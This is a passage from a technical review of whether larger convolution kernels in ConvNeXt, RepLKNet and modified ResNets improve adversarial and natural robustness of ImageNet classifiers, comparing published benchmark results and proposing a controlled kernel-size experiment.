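A ConvNeXt block starts with a 7×7 depthwise convolution, followed by layer normalisation and two 1×1 convolutions with a GELU, a smooth version of ReLU, between them. Layer normalisation rescales the channel values using a single image, whereas the batch normalisation in a ResNet uses averages over a batch. The first 1×1 layer expands the channels fourfold and the second shrinks them back, which makes the block an inverted bottleneck with the depthwise layer at its narrow end. A learned factor for each channel, called Layer Scale, multiplies the result before the shortcut adds the block's input. The block has one normalisation layer and one activation, compared with three of each in a ResNet-50 block.

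In a ConvNeXt block with C channels, the 7×7 depthwise layer has 49C weights and the two 1×1 layers together have 8C². At 384 channels, that is 18,816 and 1,179,648 weights, so the depthwise layer has 1.6% of the block's weights. A 3×3 depthwise layer would have 3,456 weights, and a standard 7×7 convolution with the same number of channels would have 7.2 million.

ConvNeXt-T has 3, 3, 9 and 3 blocks in its four stages, with 96, 192, 384 and 768 channels. The table shows how its total size and its compute on 224×224 images change with kernel size alone, calculated from the layer dimensions.

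| Kernel size | Weights | FLOPs | Share of weights in depthwise layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28.3M | 4.4 billion | 0.2% |
| 7 (standard) | 28.6M | 4.5 billion | 1.1% |
| 13 | 29.4M | 4.7 billion | 3.8% |
| 31 | 34.6M | 6.4 billion | 18% |
| 51 | 45.5M | 9.9 billion | 38% |

Kernels up to 13×13 hardly change the size of ConvNeXt, so the effect of kernel size is easier to separate from that of network size than in RobArch. With 31×31 kernels, the network has 21% more weights and 44% more FLOPs than the standard ConvNeXt.

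In the last stage, the feature map is 7×7, so a 13×13 kernel already reaches every cell from every position, and the extra weights in a larger kernel multiply only padding. RepLKNet uses 13×13 kernels in that stage.

### ConvNeXt, transformers and ResNets under AutoAttack

Singh and colleagues made the widest comparison, running AutoAttack at 4/255 on 5,000 ImageNet images against their own networks and published ones. They started adversarial training from weights trained on clean images and used heavy data augmentation. Training recipes for the published networks varied. In the table, "steps" means attack steps during training.

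| Network | Weights | FLOPs | Trained by | Epochs, steps | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.0M | 4.1 billion | Earlier work | 100, 1 | 67.44% | 35.54% |
| XCiT-S12 | 26.0M | 4.8 billion | Earlier work | 110, 1 | 72.34% | 41.78% |
| RobArch-S | 26.1M | 6.3 billion | Earlier work | 110, 3 | 70.58% | 44.12% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 28.6M | 4.5 billion | Earlier work | 110, 1 | 71.60% | 44.40% |
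| ViT-S | 22.1M | 4.6 billion | Singh and colleagues | 300, 2 | 69.22% | 44.04% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 22.3M | 4.3 billion | Singh and colleagues | 300, 2 | 69.04% | 44.22% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 28.6M | 4.5 billion | Singh and colleagues | 300, 2 | 72.40% | 48.60% |
| ResNet-101 | 44.5M | 7.9 billion | Earlier work | 90, 3 | 69.52% | 41.02% |
| ViT-M | 38.8M | 8.0 billion | Singh and colleagues | 50, 2 | 71.72% | 47.24% |
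| ConvNeXt-S | 50.1M | 8.7 billion | Singh and colleagues | 50, 2 | 74.10% | 52.32% |
| RobArch-L | 104.0M | 25.7 billion | Earlier work | 100, 3 | 73.46% | 48.92% |
| ViT-B | 86.6M | 17.6 billion | Singh and colleagues | 50, 2 | 73.32% | 50.02% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.6M | 15.4 billion | Singh and colleagues | 50, 2 | 75.62% | 54.34% |

XCiT is a transformer that also contains small depthwise convolutions. ViT is the plain vision transformer with 16×16 patches.

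With a single training recipe, ConvNeXt beat the plain transformer by 4.3 to 5.1 points at every size. Part of that gap came from the stem. After Singh and colleagues gave both families convolutional stems, ConvNeXt-T led ViT-S by only 1.4 points, and after 250 epochs ConvNeXt-B led ViT-B by 1.5 (56.14% against 54.66%). But the same ViT-B was more accurate than ConvNeXt-B under attacks not used in training, with 56.3% against 49.1% under the ℓ2 attack and 32.1% against 23.3% under the ℓ1 attack.

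The comparison between ViT-S and the isotropic ConvNeXt-S is the best controlled, because both have the same patch stem and almost the same size and compute. They differ mainly in how they mix positions: ViT-S uses attention over the whole 14×14 map, and ConvNeXt-S uses a depthwise convolution. They scored 44.04% and 44.22%, respectively. With convolutional stems, ViT-S was 2.2 points ahead. If the reach of a single layer were very important for robustness, ViT-S should have been clearly ahead in both cases. This is only weak evidence about kernel size, because attention and convolution differ in more than reach.

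The table is less informative about ResNets. The ConvNeXt-T trained by Singh and colleagues leads the ResNet-50 by 13 points, but it also trained for three times as many epochs, from better initial weights and with heavier augmentation. A fairer comparison is between RobArch-S and the earlier ConvNeXt-T trained by Debenedetti and co-authors. Both trained for 110 epochs, and they scored 44.12% and 44.40%, a difference of 14 images in 5,000. RobArch-S descends from ResNet-50 and has 3×3 kernels throughout its body. It had the advantage of three-step rather than one-step adversarial training, and it needs 40% more FLOPs, so ConvNeXt is still the more efficient design. But a network with 3×3 kernels can match a ConvNeXt of similar size, at least when neither is trained with the best recipe.

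#### Larger budgets, higher resolution and small images

ConvNeXt kept its lead at a larger perturbation budget. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned their networks trained at 4/255 for 25 more epochs at 8/255. ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem then reached 29.6% robust accuracy, ViT-S 28.2% and ConvNeXt-B 33.2%. An earlier XCiT-L, trained at 8/255 from the start, had 28.7%, and an older ResNet-50 had 19.7% at the same budget.

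They also tested their networks at higher resolutions than the 224×224 pixels used in training. Every network was most robust at 256 or 288 pixels, gaining 0.2 to 2.2 points of robust accuracy at 4/255. Upsampling had lowered robust accuracy in the small-image experiments of Huang and colleagues, but ImageNet photographs have real detail at higher resolution. A 7×7 kernel covers a smaller share of a larger image, so if this limited ConvNeXt, one might expect it to gain less than a transformer with global attention. But with convolutional stems, ConvNeXt-T gained 1.3 points and ViT-S gained 1.2.

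On small images, ConvNeXt has no such clear advantage. Singh and colleagues report that modern architectures of this kind hardly work on CIFAR-10, so they fine-tuned their ImageNet networks instead. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ConvNeXt-T reached 55.97% robust accuracy and XCiT-S reached 56.14%. On CIFAR-100, the two scored 32.30% and 32.19%. ConvNeXt-T's clean accuracy was higher by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.0 points on CIFAR-100. These scores benefit from ImageNet training, so they are not comparable to those of residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

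### The ARES-Bench comparison

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) built a second large comparison, ARES-Bench, in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. It measures the natural and adversarial robustness of 55 ImageNet models. For adversarial training they used three-step PGD at 4/255 with a step size of two thirds of the budget. Their preferred recipe for modern networks blends pairs of images (Mixup), applies random distortions (RandAugment), softens the labels slightly and averages the weights over training. They ran AutoAttack at 4/255 on 1,000 images.

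Swin, the transformer in this table, restricts attention to small windows and shrinks its feature maps over four stages, as a ResNet does. The weight counts come from the benchmark and are about 5% lower than the usual ones. The FLOPs are the standard figures for each architecture on 224×224 images.

| Network | Weights | FLOPs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24M | 4.1 billion | 67.0% | 34.1% |
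| ResNet-152 | 57M | 11.5 billion | 72.4% | 46.7% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 66M | 11.4 billion | 70.5% | 39.3% |
| ViT-S | 21M | 4.6 billion | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| ViT-B | 83M | 17.6 billion | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 48M | 8.7 billion | 77.3% | 54.3% |
| Swin-S | 47M | 8.7 billion | 76.6% | 55.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84M | 15.4 billion | 77.2% | 56.8% |
| Swin-B | 84M | 15.5 billion | 76.6% | 57.3% |
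| ConvNeXt-L | 189M | 34.4 billion | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 187M | 34.5 billion | 79.7% | 62.3% |

ConvNeXt-S beat ResNet-152 by 7.6 points with fewer weights and FLOPs. Swin beat ConvNeXt at all three sizes, but an accuracy near 55% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the gaps at the two smaller sizes could easily be chance. Singh and colleagues retested a ConvNeXt-B and a Swin-B from concurrent work, almost certainly the same models, on their 5,000 images. They got 55.82% for ConvNeXt-B and 56.16% for Swin-B, so the two designs are practically level at that size.

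From these results, Liu, Dong and colleagues concluded that the features of modern architectures matter most for adversarial robustness, and they named three: patch stems, enlarged kernels, and fewer activation and normalisation layers. The near tie with Swin partly supports this by showing that a network can be this robust without attention. But the benchmark does not test kernel size, so it gives no reason to credit larger kernels over anything else the ResNets lack. In RobArch, Peng and colleagues found that another change on the list, reducing the number of activation layers, harmed robustness.

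### From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt one step at a time

Croce and Hein (2022) came closest to separating the sources of ConvNeXt's advantage in their workshop paper *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*. They followed the steps that turned ResNet-50 into ConvNeXt, but trained the network adversarially at each stage. They trained each version first on clean images and then with 16 epochs of single-step adversarial training at 4/255. They tested on 1,000 images with the two PGD-based attacks from AutoAttack.

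| Network | ℓ∞ at 4/255 | ℓ2 | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.1% | 16.7% | 60.7% |
| GELU only | 29.6% | 13.6% | 61.8% |
| Depthwise convolution and more width only | 28.5% | 19.6% | 63.0% |
| Patch stem only | 27.4% | 35.4% | 61.4% |
| Patch stem and GELU | 33.4% | 37.6% | 64.4% |
| Patch stem, GELU, depthwise convolution | 35.0% | 38.2% | 64.6% |
| + 3-3-9-3 blocks per stage | 35.5% | 39.3% | 66.3% |
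| + inverted bottleneck | 33.3% | 28.9% | 66.0% |
| + fewer activations and normalisations | 31.5% | 37.0% | 64.6% |
| + layer normalisation | 34.0% | 39.2% | 62.6% |
| + separate downsampling layers | 34.4% | 37.7% | 64.1% |
| ConvNeXt-T without Layer Scale | 36.5% | 36.7% | 65.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.9% | 29.5% | 65.2% |

The changes interact strongly. GELU alone added 1.5 points and the patch stem alone subtracted 0.7, but together they added 5.3. The effect of a kernel change might also depend on the other changes, so RobArch's tests of large kernels in ResNet-50 don't establish what a 7×7 kernel does in a ConvNeXt.

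No row in the table changes the kernel size alone, although it grows from 3×3 in the body of ResNet-50 to 7×7 in ConvNeXt-T. The increase may be part of the inverted bottleneck row, where robust accuracy fell by 2.2 points, because the 7×7 kernel came soon after the inverted bottleneck in the original design path. It may instead be among the unlabelled changes between the last step and ConvNeXt-T without Layer Scale, where accuracy rose by 2.1 points. In both cases other things changed in the same step, and the sampling error on 1,000 images is about 1.5 points.

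In a longer run of 100 epochs, Croce and Hein trained three of these networks: a ResNet-50 with GELU, the ResNet-50 with patch stem, GELU and depthwise convolutions, and ConvNeXt-T. The networks scored 36.7%, 44.0% and 46.2% under the full AutoAttack. The second network presumably still has 3×3 kernels, since the only change made along with the depthwise convolutions was to widen the network 1.5 times, which kept the parameter count roughly constant. If so, 7.3 of the 9.5 points between ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T came without large kernels.

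The last 2.2 points come from the 7×7 kernel and all the other remaining changes combined. The kernel alone could contribute more than that, because some of the other changes seem to do harm. The inverted bottleneck may be one of them, both here and in RobArch, and a helpful kernel could be offsetting it. But a large benefit from the kernel would require the rest of the ConvNeXt design to be quite harmful, and the table shows little sign of that.

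### The effect of the training recipe

Differences between recipes are as large as the differences between architectures, and sometimes larger. Singh and colleagues took one unchanged ConvNeXt-T, with its 7×7 kernels and patch stem, through four recipes:

| Recipe for ConvNeXt-T | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights, basic augmentation, 50 epochs | 64.0% | 37.1% |
| Clean pretraining added | 69.4% | 41.6% |
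| Heavy augmentation added | 71.0% | 46.5% |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 72.4% | 48.6% |

The 11.5-point gain here is larger than the difference between ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T in Croce and Hein's 100-epoch runs. Stronger attacks during training helped much less. For ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem, going from one attack step to two raised accuracy from 46.4% to 47.5%, and going from two to three under the 300-epoch recipe added 0.7 points.

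Liu, Dong and colleagues found the same kind of effect in Swin-S, whose accuracy rose from 48.7% to 55.6% as they added their training tricks. Mixup alone gave 5.2 of those points. Raising weight decay lowered Swin-S's accuracy by up to 1.7 points, whereas Singh and colleagues saw no effect from varying it around their default. The benchmark also includes three adversarially trained ResNet-50s from different sources, with AutoAttack scores of 30.9%, 34.1% and 36.9%.

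Architectures also differ in which training recipes work for them. Heavy augmentation made ConvNeXt training fail from random initial weights but helped after clean pretraining. Single-step training is even riskier. Croce and Hein found that plain FGSM worked for both ConvNeXt-T and the modified ResNet-50 in the 16-epoch ablation but caused catastrophic overfitting in their 100-epoch runs. They had to use up to two attack steps for ConvNeXt-T and up to three for the modified ResNet-50. Debenedetti and co-authors, however, trained a ConvNeXt-T with a single step for 110 epochs without catastrophic overfitting. A study that trained every network with the same single-step recipe for long enough could therefore find ConvNeXt-T completely non-robust, but this would be little evidence about the effect of its kernels. Both networks that failed have GELU, a patch stem and depthwise convolutions,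 and one of them probably has 3×3 kernels, so the failure does not seem to require a large kernel.

Leaderboards give only limited evidence about kernel size. The standardised tests of *RobustBench* (2020) remove differences in how groups attack their networks but not in how they train them. In 2023, Peng and colleagues reported that RobArch-L had overtaken the XCiT family to lead the ImageNet leaderboard, with an AutoAttack score of 48.92%. Within months, ConvNeXt and Swin networks were above 56%, and later networks may have changed the order again. Each of these steps brought a new training recipe as well as a new architecture. Across the rankings, activation function, normalisation, stem, optimiser, augmentation and pretraining tend to change along with the kernel.

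### The missing experiment

Isolating the effect of kernel size requires adversarially training a single architecture at several kernel sizes with everything else fixed. No published study appears to have done this for ConvNeXt or RepLKNet. The closest studies are Huang and colleagues' grid of 64 networks, which used standard convolutions and small images, and Croce and Hein's ablation, which did not vary kernel size.

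*Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024) reports a kernel-size sweep of ConvNeXt-T, trained on ImageNet for 120 epochs without adversarial training. The kernels were 3×3, 7×7, 13×13, 31×31 and 51×51, and nothing else changed.

The best range of kernel sizes to test is probably 3 to 13, for example 3, 5, 7, 9 and 13. Over that range, ConvNeXt-T's number of weights varies by 4% and its FLOPs by 8%, so no correction for capacity is necessary. Extending the range to 31×31 would make capacity a confound unless the experimenters also widened the 3×3 network to the same FLOPs. It would also waste weights in the last stage.

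Training would have to use at least two attack steps to avoid the overfitting that Croce and Hein saw. It would also need the same clean pretraining for every kernel size, because ready-made weights exist for the standard 7×7 network and using them for that size alone would favour it. Singh and colleagues had the same problem with their new stems. Running the sweep under both a basic and a heavy recipe would show whether the effect of kernel size depends on the recipe, as the effect of the stem did.

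The effect of kernel size is likely to be small. In the original ConvNeXt experiments with normal training, going from 3×3 to 7×7 raised accuracy by 0.7 points. A robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 0.7 points on 5,000 images and 0.2 points on the full validation set of 50,000. A faster attack on the full set, with AutoAttack on a subset as a check, would probably distinguish the kernel sizes better than AutoAttack on 5,000 images. Each configuration would also need several random seeds, since the single-seed comparisons in this field cannot distinguish a half-point difference from noise.

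For a group that already trains robust ImageNet networks, this would be an ordinary ablation. Singh and colleagues count an epoch of two-step adversarial training as about three epochs of normal training. Training five kernel sizes with three seeds each for 50 epochs would therefore take as much compute as 2,250 epochs of normal training. Clean pretraining would add 500 epochs, at 100 per kernel size, if the seeds share it. The total is about the same as three of the 300-epoch adversarial runs, and Singh and colleagues completed at least six of those on small networks. Larger depthwise kernels may run more slowly than their FLOPs suggest, which would increase the training time somewhat.

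## Large kernels without adversarial training

The usual sources for the claim that large kernels make a classifier robust are *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) and *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (Honghao Chen and colleagues, 2024). Both studies varied kernel size in ConvNeXt and similar networks, but only with normal training, and mainly measured natural robustness, such as accuracy on blurred images or sketches. Only the 2024 paper also ran adversarial attacks, and those tests compared whole networks instead of kernel sizes.

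### RepLKNet on natural shifts

Chen and colleagues compared RepLKNet-31B, whose kernels reach 31×31, with ResNet-50, ViT and BiT (a family of greatly enlarged ResNets with 3×3 kernels) on six benchmarks. All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images, and then fine-tuned on the usual thousand ImageNet classes.

| Benchmark | Test images | Measure | RepLKNet-31B | ViT |
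|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Blur, noise, weather and other corruptions | Mean corruption error (lower is better) | 36.5% | 45.5% (ViT-L) |
| ImageNet-P | Sequences of slight changes to one image | Mean flip rate (lower is better) | 29.2% | 33.1% (ViT-L) |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that fool a ResNet-50 | Accuracy | 29.4% | 28.1% (ViT-L) |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | Accuracy | 43.9% | 40.6% (ViT-L) |
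| ImageNet-9 | Objects on the background of a random class | Accuracy | 88.2% | 81.7% (ViT-L) |
| ImageNet-O | Objects from outside the thousand classes | Area under the precision-recall curve | 78.9% | 68.0% (ViT-B) |

The result for ImageNet-C is the most striking, since BiT had a mean corruption error of 58.3% and ResNet-50 had 76.7%. This measure adds up a network's errors over five levels of severity, divides the sum by AlexNet's errors and averages over corruption types. At the highest severity alone, RepLKNet-31B was 49.2% accurate and ViT-L was 49.9% accurate. The nine-point lead in mean corruption error must therefore come from the milder corruptions or from differences between the two measures.

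ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs that happen to be hard to classify. Its creators call them "natural adversarial examples", but good accuracy on them does not imply resistance to an attacker.

To test whether the kernels were responsible, Chen and colleagues replaced every large kernel in RepLKNet-31B with a 3×3 one and trained the new network with the same schedule and augmentation. The ImageNet-C column here gives accuracy at the highest severity.

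| Network | Kernel size | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepLKNet, small kernels | 3 | Not given | 14.6% | 32.9% | 39.1% |
| BiT-r152×4 | 3 | 85.4% | 13.2% | 33.8% | 39.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 7 | 85.8% | 33.9% | 45.5% | 53.2% |
| RepLKNet-31B | up to 31 | 85.2% | 29.4% | 43.9% | 49.2% |
| ViT-B | None | 84.0% | 26.7% | 38.0% | 42.2% |

Shrinking the kernels halved the accuracy on ImageNet-A and lowered the other two scores by 10 to 11 points. Network size is unlikely to be the reason, because the 31×31 version has only about a tenth more weights. BiT-r152×4, which was designed with 3×3 kernels, scored almost the same as the 3×3 RepLKNet on all three benchmarks despite its high clean accuracy. This makes it less likely that the 3×3 RepLKNet scored poorly only because Ding and colleagues designed the rest of the network around large kernels.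 Together, the two networks are good evidence that small kernels limit natural robustness.

ConvNeXt-B, with 7×7 kernels, beat RepLKNet-31B on all three benchmarks, so these results are not evidence that very large kernels are necessary. The two networks differ in many other ways, but any benefit of 31×31 kernels over 7×7 ones was too small to outweigh those differences.

### ConvNeXt-T from 3×3 to 51×51

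The 2024 paper's better controlled experiment is a 120-epoch sweep of ConvNeXt-T that changed only the kernel size and used the ordinary ImageNet training set, without ImageNet-21K. The weight counts were calculated earlier from the layer dimensions.

| Kernel size | Weights | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28.3M | 79.4% | 5.20% | 28.87% |
| 7 | 28.6M | 80.7% | 7.76% | 29.86% |
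| 13 | 29.4M | 81.3% | 9.89% | 30.97% |
| 31 | 34.6M | 81.4% | 10.20% | 31.34% |
| 51 | 45.5M | 81.6% | 10.71% | 31.77% |

Most of the benefit comes from enlarging kernels to 13×13. Going from 3×3 to 13×13 raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by 4.7 points with only 4% more weights. Going from 13×13 to 51×51 added another 0.8 points, but with 55% more weights and about twice the FLOPs. Chen and colleagues conclude that kernels beyond 13×13 increase robustness further. However, the extra capacity could explain that gain just as well, and a difference as small as the 0.3 points between 13×13 and 31×31 could be chance.

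The gains also partly reflect a generally better classifier. Over the whole range, accuracy rose by 2.9 points on ImageNet-R and by 2.2 points on clean images. The exception is ImageNet-A, where accuracy doubled.

Even that doubling is small next to the effect of model size and pretraining data. The 7×7 ConvNeXt-T scored 7.76% on ImageNet-A. The ConvNeXt-B in the earlier comparison scored 33.9% with the same kernel size, but it is about three times as large and was pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Chen and colleagues say they did not have the resources to repeat the sweep on ImageNet-21K, so it is unclear how much kernel size matters in ConvNeXts with that pretraining.

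### Occlusion and noise

Chen and colleagues ran several further experiments to find out why large kernels help. In one, they divided each image into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels and blacked out between 10% and 90% of them. When they chose the patches at random, typical convolutional networks failed badly once half of the image was missing. RepLKNet and ViT performed much better, and RepLKNet outperformed ViT at the highest masking levels.

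They also hid only the patches that showed the object, which they located with DINO, a transformer whose attention tends to pick out the foreground. With half of the foreground information hidden, RepLKNet-31B lost 25.1 points of accuracy, ViT-B lost 44.4 and the 3×3 RepLKNet lost 61.8. A plausible reason is that a wide window lets a single layer combine visible fragments on either side of a gap, while a 3×3 window inside the gap covers only black pixels.

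Another experiment added random noise in one band of spatial frequencies at a time. High-frequency noise changes from pixel to pixel, and low-frequency noise varies slowly across the image. ResNet-50 was most vulnerable to high frequencies and ViT to low ones. RepLKNet lost at most 6% over most of the spectrum. In a high-frequency band, the 3×3 version lost 10.6 points and the 31×31 version lost 5.0, so kernel size probably accounts for much of the difference.

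Random noise is a much easier test than an attack, because random changes mostly cancel, while an attacker can choose changes that all push the output the same way, as with the large first-layer filters. For a linear classifier with equally large weights on all 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image, an attack is about 390 times as effective as noise of the same size. Deep networks are not linear, but the gap is similarly wide in practice. An attacker can also use whichever frequencies a network handles worst.

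The remaining experiments are descriptive:

- **Removing blocks.** After the removal of a third of the blocks from a trained network, RepLKNet and ViT-L kept about 75% accuracy and ViT-B fell to nearly zero.
- **Distribution of weights.** Early layers of RepLKNet contain a mixture of kernels with weight near the centre and kernels with weight further out. In later layers, more of the weight lies far from the centre.
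- **Feature variance.** The variance of RepLKNet's feature maps stays low in the early layers, whereas in ResNet and ViT it is high from the start.

Chen and colleagues offer these as possible explanations of natural robustness and acknowledge that they have no theoretical proof.

### Depthwise kernels in modified ResNets

Wang and colleagues asked which parts of a transformer's design make it robust to natural shifts, and whether a convolutional network could use them. They replaced the blocks of a ResNet with one of four kinds that use depthwise convolutions, then adjusted the number of channels and blocks to match the 4.6 billion FLOPs of the transformer DeiT-S. They trained all the networks in their main comparison with the same 300-epoch recipe, so differences in training cannot explain the results.

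Wang and colleagues used depthwise layers because even 5×5 kernels would bring a standard ResNet-50 to 7.4 billion FLOPs. In three of the depthwise networks, enlarging the kernels from 3×3 to 13×13 adds only about 0.3 billion. The same change adds 1.4 billion in the fourth, an inverted bottleneck, because its depthwise layer is in the widest part and filters four times as many channels. They concede that this makes the comparison somewhat unfair for that network.

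Clean accuracy and natural robustness generally improved as kernel size increased through 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13, but the gains levelled off at the largest sizes. Training the inverted bottleneck with 11×11 kernels could become unstable. Adding small kernels in parallel during training, as Ding and colleagues did in RepLKNet, made 11×11 kernels usable there.

The other two design changes were a stem that cuts the image into 16×16 patches and the removal of two of the three activation layers and two of the three normalisation layers in each block. With all three changes, the networks beat DeiT-S on nearly every test of corruptions, sketches and renditions. The paper concludes that a much larger kernel is "necessary for securing model robustness", but its results support this less clearly once the other two changes are in place. The table shows the change in each score when only the kernel grew,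 from 3×3 to 7×7 in the inverted bottleneck and to 11×11 in the other blocks. Stylized-ImageNet contains photographs repainted with the texture of another picture. For ImageNet-C, a negative number is an improvement.

| Block | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depthwise bottleneck | +2.4 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Inverted bottleneck | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
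| Inverted, depthwise layer first | +1.6 | −0.6 | +0.7 | +1.4 |
| Inverted, depthwise layer last | +1.3 | +0.9 | −1.1 | −0.6 |

Only the Stylized-ImageNet results improved in all four networks. The other changes were mostly small and went in both directions, while scores for the finished networks varied by 0.1 to 0.6 points between random seeds. The kernel mattered more with the ordinary ResNet stem, where 11×11 kernels cut the ImageNet-C error by 2.1 to 4.1 points.

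The 16×16 patches probably explain the difference. They shrink the feature map to 14×14 from the first stage onward, so even a 3×3 kernel covers 48×48 pixels of the image, which makes large kernels less necessary.

Different designs also do best on different natural shifts. On ImageNet-A, the four finished networks scored between 11.8% and 14.0%, compared with 19.9% for DeiT-S. Raising the resolution from 224 to 320 pixels narrowed the gap, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the objects in ImageNet-A are unusually small.

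### Attacks on RepLKNet

Wang and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks, but Chen and colleagues ran three kinds, and RepLKNet-31B did better than ResNet-50 and ViT under each. Chen and colleagues conclude that large-kernel networks have "broader and stronger adversarial robustness", but their tests are too weak to support this.

The first kind of attack was FGSM, with budgets from 0.1 to 0.4. At 0.3, ResNet-50 and ViT had almost no accuracy left, while RepLKNet still had 35.7%. If the budget refers to pixel values between 0 and 1, then 0.3 is about 76/255. According to the paper, however, the inputs were normalised with ImageNet's mean and standard deviation, so the budget may apply to the normalised values, which would make it about 17/255. Either way, 35.7% can't be RepLKNet's true robust accuracy. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B of Singh and colleagues scored 33.2% under AutoAttack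 at only 8/255, and a normally trained network could not plausibly do better at twice that budget. FGSM must have missed perturbations that a stronger attack would find, probably because a single step of that size overshoots them.

The PGD tests had the opposite problem, because their budgets were tiny. Chen and colleagues ran five steps with budgets from 0.002 to 0.008, then fixed the budget at 0.006 and increased the number of steps. RepLKNet stayed ahead of ResNet-50 and ViT throughout the second test, and it clearly led ViT at the larger budgets of the first. A budget of 0.006 is about 1.5/255 if pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, and only about 0.3/255 if they are normalised. Normally trained networks with large kernels have shown this kind of advantage before, and in Gavrikov and Keuper's ResNet-20 experiments it was large at 1/255 but gone at 8/255.

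The third test used TAIG, an attack that builds adversarial examples on one network and tests them on another. At a budget of 0.03, it fooled RepLKNet-31B on 39.2% of images, compared with 44.6% for a BiT, 47.7% for ResNet-50, 54.9% for ViT-L and 62.3% for ViT-B. The order was the same at budgets of 0.06 and 0.1. But the examples used against the convolutional networks came from ViT-B, and those used against the transformers came from RepLKNet-31B, so the gap between the two families could reflect which network produced the better examples. The convolutional networks were all tested on the same examples, and RepLKNet's rate was about five percentage points lower than BiT's. A transferred attack is also weaker than one that uses the target's own gradients.

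All three tests compared different architectures, and none included the 3×3 version of RepLKNet, the only network that would have isolated the effect of kernel size.

### AutoAttack on normally trained networks

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues tested 326 ImageNet classifiers, including many ConvNeXts, in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025). Their standard measure of adversarial robustness combined FGSM and ten-step PGD at 8/255, and expressed the result as a share of each network's clean accuracy. They also ran AutoAttack as a check. Its budget was probably 4/255, because a ConvNeXt-B from Singh and colleagues kept about 55% accuracy, close to its published score at that budget.

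AutoAttack left nearly all the networks without adversarial training below 10% accuracy. The most relevant comparison covers eleven pairs of networks, six of them ConvNeXts, with one normally trained and one adversarially trained network in each pair. On average, the normally trained networks kept 4% of their clean accuracy and the adversarially trained ones kept 68%. Even if the other five normally trained networks had kept none, the ConvNeXts could have averaged only about 8%, so their 7×7 kernels did not make up for the lack of adversarial training.

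More training data did not help much either. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-21K kept 4% of their clean accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 3% for the same or similar designs trained on ordinary ImageNet. Pretraining could therefore explain part of RepLKNet's natural robustness without making it resistant to strong attacks.

The same study shows how much weak attacks can overstate robustness. Hesse and colleagues compared 19 ordinary networks with versions trained longer and with heavy augmentation, but without adversarial examples. Under FGSM and PGD, the share of clean accuracy that survived rose from 12% to 47%, close to the 52% for adversarially trained networks. Under AutoAttack, it rose only from 3% to 5%. They had attributed the improvement to a greater distance between the images and the decision boundary, but the AutoAttack figures fit gradient masking better. RepLKNet's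 lead under five-step PGD could have the same cause. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that many proposed defences also looked robust until stronger attacks got around their masked gradients.

Hesse and colleagues kept FGSM and PGD as their main measure because most networks scored too similarly under AutoAttack. That choice is reasonable for ranking ordinary classifiers on many qualities at once, but it makes the scores a poor measure of security.

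### From natural shifts to adversarial training

The natural-shift results are probably a poor guide to adversarial robustness. Across the 326 networks, Hesse and colleagues found that adversarial robustness had a rank correlation of 0.01 with accuracy on corrupted images and −0.08 with accuracy on unfamiliar styles, neither significantly different from zero. These figures come from the weaker attacks, though the paper reports that its statistically significant correlations also held under AutoAttack.

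The design changes that Wang and colleagues recommend are a more direct test, because other groups have tried two of the three under adversarial training. Peng and colleagues found that removing activation layers lowered robust accuracy. Singh and colleagues found that convolutional stems were more robust to attack than patch stems, whereas Wang and colleagues found that 16×16 patches gave better natural robustness than a convolutional stem in most of their comparisons. Since neither benefit carried over to adversarial training, there is little reason to assume that the benefit of large kernels does.

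Running AutoAttack at 4/255 or 8/255 on the five ConvNeXt-Ts from the 2024 sweep would probably give scores close to zero at every kernel size, which would confirm that large kernels alone do not protect a network but would not rank the kernel sizes. Smaller budgets would be more informative. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports AutoAttack results at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Running the same four tests on the ConvNeXt-Ts would show whether the advantage of large kernels at about 1/255 survives a strong attack and how quickly it fades as the budget grows. At 4/255 and 8/255, differences between kernel sizes would be measurable only if all five networks were adversarially trained first.

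## What theory says about larger kernels

Without a kernel-size sweep of an adversarially trained ConvNeXt, we have to rely on three arguments from theory and experiments. They concern how much of an image effectively influences a unit, which patterns small kernels tend to learn, and how many pixels an attacker can use against a single filter. Together they suggest that large kernels should help a normally trained network against random noise and very faint attacks, but they give little reason to expect a large gain after adversarial training.

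### How the effective receptive field grows

Luo and colleagues derived the size of the effective receptive field by following a gradient backwards from one output unit. They started with a stack of n layers that have k×k kernels, equal weights and no activation functions. Each layer spreads the gradient evenly over k positions in each direction. Along one axis, the final spread has the same shape as the distribution of a sum of n random steps, each drawn uniformly from k neighbouring positions. One step has variance (k² − 1)/12, and the variances of independent steps add, so the standard deviation of the spread is

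√( n(k² − 1)/12 ), or roughly 0.29·k·√n.

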